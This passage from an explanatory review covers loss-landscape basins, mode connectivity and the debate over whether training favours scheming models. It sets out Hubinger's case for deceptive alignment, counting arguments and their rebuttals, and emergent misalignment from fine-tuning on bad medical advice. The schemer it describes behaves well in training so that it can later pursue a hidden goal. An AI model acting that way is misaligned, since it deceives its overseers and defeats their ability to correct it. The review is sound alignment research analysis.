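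Such relabelling is enough to create a barrier. In the model with two hidden units, (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) are the same network with the units swapped. Halfway between them, every weight is ½, the output at x = 1 is ½ instead of 1, and the loss is 0.25. Swapping the units of one network before interpolating removes the barrier, because the two networks then have identical weights.

Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2022) conjectured that this accounts for the barriers in general, and that once the neurons are matched up, networks that SGD finds from different starts lie in a single basin. If so, the early commitment that Frankle and colleagues found might be little more than a choice of neuron order. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2023) supported the conjecture in *Git Re-Basin*, using methods that reorder one network's neurons to match the other's as closely as possible. But Kiss,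 Muntag and colleagues (2026) point out in *BUMP* that this demonstration needed a particular kind of normalisation and networks 16 to 32 times wider than usual. In their ResNet-20 experiments, large barriers remained after matching, both at the normal width and at twice that width.

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have further symmetries. Their layers read from and write to a shared channel, and one can rotate the channel's coordinates without changing the network's output if all those layers are rotated to match. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, included these rotations and adjusted the matching by gradient descent to lower the loss of the mixed network. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, transformed both networks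 instead of one and used networks with up to about 7 billion weights.

| Study | Networks | Barrier before matching | Barrier after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theus and colleagues | Small image transformer, CIFAR-10 | 1.69 | 0.00 |
| Theus and colleagues | Small GPT-2 | 4.35 | 0.41 |
| Li and Shen | Pythia-160M | 6.28 | 0.18 |
| Li and Shen | Pythia-6.9B | 3.74 | 0.18 |
| Li and Shen | OLMo-7B | 8.10 | 1.53 |

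These reductions are large. A barrier of 3.74 multiplies perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, by about 42, while a barrier of 0.18 multiplies it by about 1.2. But the billion-parameter result is weaker evidence for a single basin than the barrier of 0.18 suggests. Li and Shen adjusted the matching on text from WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, and measured the barrier on held-out text from the same collection. The two original Pythia-6.9B models have perplexities of about 13, but a mixture of 90 per cent of one and 10 per cent of the other reaches 9.7, which is better than either. The matching has probably fitted the mixtures to Wikipedia text as well as removing differences in labelling. Measured from 9.7, the rise to 15.7 at the midpoint is a barrier of 0.48.

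The mixtures also do badly on other tests. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the original Pythia-410M answers 81.5 per cent correctly, while the matched mixture answers 60.0 per cent correctly. Li and Shen suggest that a larger training budget for the matching may preserve more of this ability.

Labelling can't be the whole story in any case. Relabelled copies agree on every input, whereas networks from different starts make different mistakes.

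### Why training stays where it is

A test of early commitment that ignores labels could compare networks' behavior. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that measured volumes, did this on MNIST in *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*. At many points during an SGD run, they copied the network and finished training the copy on the full dataset at every step, which removes the noise. Each copy then settled in the valley the run was in when the copy was made. They compared the finished copies by which test images they got wrong.

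Copies taken early in training ended in different places from copies taken later. Copies taken after a certain point, called the freezing time, all made similar mistakes. In most settings, freezing happened by the time the network first classified every training image correctly. Among copies taken before the freezing time, later ones tended to reach flatter minima with lower test loss. Larger steps or smaller batches, which make SGD noisier, delayed the freezing and led to flatter final minima.

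This picture is compatible with both views. While the run can still move between valleys, it tends to move into flatter ones, roughly as the volume hypothesis would suggest. Then it freezes, and the result depends on which valley it happened to be in. Test accuracy varied little between settings in this experiment, though, so the practical stakes were low.

Freezing seems at odds with the curves of 2018, because SGD should be able to wander along the low-loss paths that connect solutions. Di Carlo and colleagues answer that the paths are level but vary in width. Suppose the loss is ½g(y)x², where y is the position along the path, x is the distance from it, and g(y) is the curvature across it. The loss is zero everywhere on the path (x = 0), but noise of strength T keeps x away from zero, so that the average of x² is T/g(y). The average slope along the path is then ½g′(y) · T/g(y), which pushes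 the network towards smaller g, where the path is wider. (Di Carlo and colleagues drop the factor ½, which doesn't affect the direction.) In the long run, the time the network spends near each y is proportional to 1/√g(y), the same dependence on curvature as in the formula for the volume of a basin.

This effect compounds across many dimensions. Where the curvature is 10 per cent higher in each of 1,000 directions, the network is less likely to be found by a factor of 1.1⁵⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10²⁰. Physicists call this an entropic barrier because it comes from the amount of room available and would vanish without noise.

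Di Carlo and colleagues used the elastic-band method to connect image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, and found that the curvature did rise between the ends of the path while the loss stayed low. They then placed networks partway along a path and ran SGD, returning the weights to the path every 15 steps. The networks drifted back to an end, even over a stretch where the loss increased slightly. Smaller batches and larger steps sped up the drift, as expected if noise causes it. When they repeated the copying experiment, the curvature still rose between copies that had split too late to have a loss barrier between them.

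The experiment is limited because the networks had to be forced back to the path, which they otherwise left altogether. It therefore measures a force along a few chosen paths, not how often SGD crosses from one solution to another. There are many other low-loss paths, and Di Carlo and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may favour unrepresentative ones. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and it means that local volume can help trap a network where it is, even if a larger region lies further along the path.

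The optimiser also affects where a training run ends. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, constructed a small network in which two common optimisers, AdamW and Muon, both reach zero loss, but no zero-loss path connects their solutions. They did find low-loss paths between the two optimisers' solutions in GPT-2-type language models, although the structure of the weight matrices changed along those paths.

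### Language models that learn different rules

For alignment, the interesting case is when training runs perform alike on the training task but behave differently elsewhere. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) documented this in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, varying only the random starting weights of the final classifier layer and the order of the examples. Every run scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on ordinary test sentences.

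They then tested the models on sentences in which subject and object were swapped. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only checks for shared words will answer that it does. Accuracy on these sentences ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent, which a developer could not have predicted from the ordinary scores.

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2023) connected such differences to the loss landscape in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*. They measured loss barriers between fine-tuned text classifiers and found that the models fell into clusters. Loss stayed low along the straight line between two models in the same cluster but rose between models in different clusters. On specially designed test sentences, one cluster behaved as if word order hardly mattered, while another relied on rules of thumb about syntax. The barriers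 appeared even in the loss on ordinary test data. Differences in how the neurons are ordered are unlikely to explain the barriers, because all the models started from the same pretrained weights.

This is the best evidence that ending training in one region rather than another can mean learning a different rule. But it comes from fine-tuning on narrow tasks, and the rules are simple ones that the researchers already knew how to test for.

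In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) argue that if two models are not linearly connected, after allowing for symmetries, they rely on different mechanisms. They call two models mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave their predictions unchanged. For instance, an image classifier that relies on a misleading background cue differs in mechanism from one that ignores it. In their experiments on image data with planted cues, ordinary fine-tuning on clean data could leave a model's reliance on the cue intact. They therefore designed a fine-tuning method that produces a model not linearly connected to the original model.

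The principle holds in only one direction, and it needs the exception for symmetries. The relabelled networks (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) have a barrier between them but give the same output for every input, so a raw barrier doesn't show that two models will behave differently.

The absence of a loss barrier between two models also does not show that they will behave alike. Suppose a model computes f(x₁, x₂) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and x₂ is zero in every training example. The weights (1, 0) and (1, 100) fit the data equally well, as does every point on the straight line between them, but their outputs differ by 100 when x₂ equals 1. A barrier can only reflect differences that affect the loss on the data used to measure it, so there may be no barrier between a model that never misbehaves and one that misbehaves only on inputs absent from those data.

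## What basin size is said to show about an AI's goals

Basin size is evidence about an AI's goals only if models with some kinds of goals fill more of parameter space than models with other kinds. In 2022, several writers on alignment forums tried to work out what makes a basin broad, hoping to learn which kinds of models training is more likely to produce.

### What makes a basin broad

*Information Loss --> Basin flatness* (Hebbar, 2022) starts from the gradients of a network's training outputs with respect to its weights. These gradients determine the curvature of the loss at a perfect fit. A small change to the weights alters at least one training output unless it is perpendicular to all the gradients, so the set of perfect solutions can extend only in perpendicular directions. If a network has N weights and its gradients span r independent directions, the set of perfect solutions around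 it has at most N − r dimensions.

Suppose the training inputs are x = 1 and x = 2, with targets 1 and 2. In the two-weight model f(x) = θ₁·θ₂·x, the gradients of f at θ₁ = θ₂ = 1 are (1, 1) for the first input and (2, 2) for the second. These are parallel, so r = 1, and every point on the curve θ₁·θ₂ = 1 that fits the first example also fits the second. In the model f(x) = θ₁·x + θ₂, the gradients are (1, 1) and (2, 1), so r = 2. The only perfect solution is θ₁ = 1, θ₂ = 0, and it has no flat direction.

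Hebbar argued that gradients usually become dependent because a network discards information. If several training inputs produce identical activations at some layer, their gradients are identical for every later weight and can differ only for earlier ones. However many such inputs there are, their gradients span at most p + 1 directions, where p is the number of earlier weights. A network that merges its inputs early is therefore likely to have more flat directions. All else being equal, Hebbar expected a solution set with more dimensions to have a larger region of attraction, and so to be a more likely result of training. However, dependent gradients do not prove that a network has discarded information. The two-weight model has parallel gradients for the inputs 1 and 2 but still gives them different outputs.

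One can also read the Hessian weight by weight. The derivative of the output with respect to one weight is a function of the input, which some of the forum work calls a feature. For the model θ₁·x + θ₂, the features are x and the constant 1. Under squared error, the entries of the Hessian are sums of products of two features, so a basin is broad if the network has few independent features and they are small. But the rescaling objection applies here too, because writing the line as θ₁·10x + θ₂ makes the first feature ten times larger without changing which functions the model can compute.

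In a discussion with Hebbar in the comments on the post, Spencer Becker-Kahn objected that the main result is a standard theorem about smooth functions. It uses no facts about layers, initialisation or gradient descent, so Becker-Kahn doubted that it could lead to a substantial conclusion about deep learning. The simple formula for the Hessian also assumes squared error, but language models are trained with a different loss. Interpretability researchers normally use "feature" for something a network represents, such as a concept, which is not obviously the same as a derivative with respect to a weight. Large language models also tend to be trained on more tokens than they have weights, in which case counting examples does not guarantee any flat directions.

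In early experiments on networks with about 20 weights and four training examples, Hebbar found that the dimension of the solution set hardly predicted which solution training would find. Adding weights made solutions with extra flat directions rarer, yet the networks generalised more consistently from run to run. Hebbar later wrote that the original post had not held up well.

*Broad Basins and Data Compression* (2022) describes a similar test on XOR, the task of answering 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The team trained small networks of several widths, with 150 random starts for each graph, and counted the flat directions by counting near-zero eigenvalues of the final Hessian. They expected most runs to reach the maximum number of flat directions. The most common number was slightly lower, and the maximum became rarer as the networks grew wider.

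One proposed explanation is that there are more of the slightly smaller basins. Tosses of a biased coin show the same pattern. If a coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time, the most probable sequence of ten tosses is ten heads, at 35 per cent. But getting nine heads and one tail in any order is more likely, at 39 per cent, because the tail can come in any of ten places. Similarly, training can arrive most often at a kind of solution that doesn't have the largest basin, if that kind has enough basins. This matters for any claim about an AI's goals, since many different goals might lead to the same behaviour in training.

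### Hubinger's case for deception

Evan Hubinger, who mentored Hebbar on this work, argues in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) that schemers are the default outcome of machine learning, whether path dependence is low or high. Schemers are models that behave well in training in order to pursue a different goal later.

Hubinger assumes that training has become so varied and demanding that a model can do well only if it fully understands what its developers want. Three kinds of model then behave identically in training. An internally aligned model has the training objective as its own goal. A corrigibly aligned model has the goal of finding out what the developers want and doing it. A schemer, which Hubinger calls deceptively aligned, has some other long-term goal and behaves well so that training will not change that goal. Hubinger compares them to three people who follow the Bible: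 Jesus, who shares God's values; Martin Luther, who wants to do whatever the Bible tells him; and Blaise Pascal, who fears hell but would rather study mathematics.

If path dependence is low, training finds much the same solution every time, and Hubinger expects it to be a simple one, meaning that it takes few bits to specify in the weights. Internally aligned models, corrigibly aligned models and schemers all need the same knowledge of the world and the same ability to plan, so they differ mainly in their goals. An internally aligned model has to store the whole training objective, which may be very complicated, and a corrigibly aligned model has to store a precise pointer to what the developers want. A schemer can have any long-term goal, such as collecting gold coins, so its goal can stay short even as the training objective becomes more complex. It can work out what the developers want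 while it is running, from what it already knows about the world.

A preference for fast computation favours the honest models, because a schemer has to take extra reasoning steps to get from its own goal to the behaviour that training rewards. Hubinger doubts that this will help much. He points to a translation experiment in which the smallest networks that could fit the training data performed worst on test data, while larger ones did better. He infers that a strong preference for speed would make models generalise badly, so developers will probably move away from it.

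If path dependence is high, the model's final goal depends on which changes gradient descent makes first. Suppose a model begins with rough stand-ins for the objective, such as a coin detector that sometimes makes mistakes. As it learns about the world, its knowledge of what training rewards becomes more accurate than the detector. Gradient descent could perfect the detector or replace it with a pointer to this knowledge, but either would take many small corrections. Hubinger thinks it is easier to turn the existing goal into a long-term one. The model would then see that it should act as though it shared the training objective for now, and its performance would improve at once. After that, training would do little to change the goal, because the model would perform equally well with any other.

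He cites Mingard and colleagues as evidence for low path dependence and the BERT experiments as evidence for high path dependence, and leans slightly towards low. He also acknowledges that it is unclear how large the gap is between schemers and honest models. If each additional bit halves a model's share of parameter space, a gap of 10 bits is a factor of about 1,000, which a modest change to training might overcome. A gap of 10,000 bits is a factor with more than 3,000 digits.

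The argument about simplicity depends on the goal being a separate part of the model with its own length. Hubinger says he doesn't necessarily expect real models to look like this. The argument about paths depends on guesses about which improvements are easy for gradient descent to make. The talk offers no measurements for either argument.

### Counting functions or counting weights

*Scheming AIs*, a report by the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith, gives a more general version of the argument. In its strict counting argument, a non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to get high reward, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal. Since there are "more" schemers, we should expect SGD to select one, other things equal. Carlsmith prefers a "hazy" version, in which there seem to be lots of ways for a model to end up a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there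 is some reason training would avoid it. He concedes that the hazy version is not especially principled.

Belrose and Pope (2024) reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalise. Their example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible sums. The number of functions that answer all 992 training problems correctly therefore has more than 430 million digits, and almost all of those functions get nearly everything else wrong. If training picked one at random, the network would fail on new problems, but networks trained on this task do generalise.

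Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but generalize badly, so a limit on what they can represent doesn't explain why training avoids these functions. Belrose and Pope cite experiments with deliberately poisoned networks, which fit the training data almost perfectly but do no better than chance on new data. These networks are often close in parameter space to ones that generalize well, but ordinary training doesn't find them.

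Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no known reason to favour one. Its results depend on how we divide the possibilities. For example, dividing them into "it happens" and "it doesn't" would give every event a probability of 50 per cent. They also reject the idea that a model contains a goal separate from its behaviour. They put the probability that future AI systems will spontaneously become schemers at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

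Hubinger answered that he had meant to count the parameter settings, or the programs, that implement each function, and never the functions themselves. Simple functions have many more of these settings. Suppose a network has 100 weights, each of which is either 0 or 1. A general rule that requires particular values for 20 weights leaves 80 free, so 2⁸⁰ settings implement it. A memorised table that requires particular values for 90 leaves 10 free, so 2¹⁰ settings implement it. Even if there are a billion such tables, the general rule has about a trillion times as many settings as all the tables combined. By this count, the addition network should generalise.

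This answer escapes the parody. (The 2022 talk was imprecise here, since it counted "essentially only one" internally aligned model, although rescaling alone gives any such model infinitely many parameter settings.) But the answer also removes what made the original argument persuasive. It is easy to see that many goals would suit a schemer, but the argument now depends on schemers filling more of parameter space. That is a claim about how networks implement goals, and it could easily be false.

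Suppose an honest model in the same 100-weight network requires 60 particular values, and a schemer with any one goal requires 70. The honest model then has 1,024 times as many settings as that schemer, so schemers are in the majority only if more than 1,024 different goals would lead to scheming. If a schemer requires only 50 values, one such goal is enough. Hubinger's simplicity argument in effect supports something like the 50-value case, because a short goal takes up few weights. Belrose and Pope argue for something like the 70-value case. They point out that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when the input changes slightly, while a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically when it notices a subtle sign that it could succeed.

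Nobody appears to have measured these quantities. Scherlis and Belrose's method gives only a lower bound on the volume around one given network, and that bound may be far too low. To use it here, someone would need a schemer that arose in ordinary training, a comparable honest model, and some way to count the other regions that contain each kind of model. Belrose suggested that Hubinger base a counting argument on the Gaussian process that describes very wide networks. Hubinger agreed that this was the right sort of argument, but said it was hard to connect such low-level properties to something like deception.

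Existing evidence about generalisation does not settle the question either. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay cites Langosco and colleagues (2023), who trained an agent on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level. The agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of training episodes was enough to correct this, although many strange rules would also have fitted the new episodes. This suggests that a little extra data can rule out a wrong goal. But another commenter replies that the agent was far too simple to scheme. A capable schemer would seek the coin wherever it was, because training rewards that, so no such example could rule out its goal.

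### Simpler solutions that do slightly worse

Hubinger's schemer performs exactly as well in training as an honest model, but Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that training could miss the intended solution even if it is the only one with the lowest possible loss. They apply the trade-off between loss and the learning coefficient λ to a complex, aligned solution and a simple, misaligned one. The aligned solution might have to represent thousands of pages of rules, exceptions and moral distinctions. A shortcut that satisfies most of them could have a slightly higher loss and a much lower λ, and Bayesian inference would favor it until there was enough data. They add that compressing models to run on phones or robots could make the problem worse, because developers who do this accept lower accuracy in return for lower complexity.

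More data eventually makes such a shortcut improbable, but it would not do the same to a schemer with the same loss as the honest model. In that case only the λ ln n terms differ, where n is the number of training examples. If the schemer's λ is 50 and the honest model's is 51, the posterior odds favour the schemer by a factor of about n, so a million examples would give odds of about a million to one. If the honest model has the lower λ, the odds favour it in the same way. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues don't estimate λ for either kind of model, and they present their result as a proof of concept.

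### Narrow and general misalignment

Researchers have compared the breadth of two misaligned solutions in a language model. They studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on harmful examples from one narrow domain makes it misbehave in many others. After they fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, it gave bad advice on about 60 per cent of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40 per cent of general questions unrelated to medicine.

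To get a model that misbehaved only on medical questions, they had to add a penalty for any change in its answers on other subjects. This produced bad medical advice up to 65 per cent of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. They then compared the narrow and general solutions in three ways:

- **Efficiency.** They scaled the fine-tuned weights up and down and measured the training loss at each size. The general solution reached a lower loss, and did so with a smaller change to the model.
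- **Stability.** They added random noise to the fine-tuned weights. The loss of the narrow solution rose faster at every noise level.
- **Further training.** They removed the penalty and continued training from the narrow solution. The model became generally misaligned.

The noise test is close to a direct measurement of flatness, and ordinary fine-tuning finds the flatter, general solution. This fits the volume hypothesis but isn't a clean test of it, because the general solution also has a lower loss, so gradient descent should move towards it whatever the sizes of the basins. One of the researchers suggests that the narrow solution has a higher loss because the model has to recognise medical questions before it misbehaves, and each failure to recognise one adds a lot to the training loss.

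Both solutions in the experiment were misaligned by design, because the training data rewarded bad advice, and neither was compared with an honest model. The experiment therefore doesn't show that broad misalignment is a large basin into which models naturally fall. If anything, it suggests that behaviour which depends on a condition is hard to learn. That could mean training is less likely to produce schemers, which behave well only until they have an opportunity to do otherwise. Hubinger could reply that a schemer doesn't need a conditional rule in its weights, because it has one fixed goal and works out from the situation when to behave well.

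The path of fine-tuning seems to matter less for emergent misalignment than it did for BERT. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried 29 learning-rate schedules on one combination of model and training domain, and none produced a solution that fitted the narrow data equally well without the broad misalignment. The search was limited, because changing the schedule is only one way to change the path. They also found that a model's internal activations before the narrow fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. The result therefore depends on what the model learned in earlier training, whereas most volume estimates are based on random starting weights, which are very different from those of a pretrained model.

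Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, may favour some motives for reasons unrelated to volume. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* hypothesises that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. In its toy model, reward-seeking reasoning can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the training is diverse enough.
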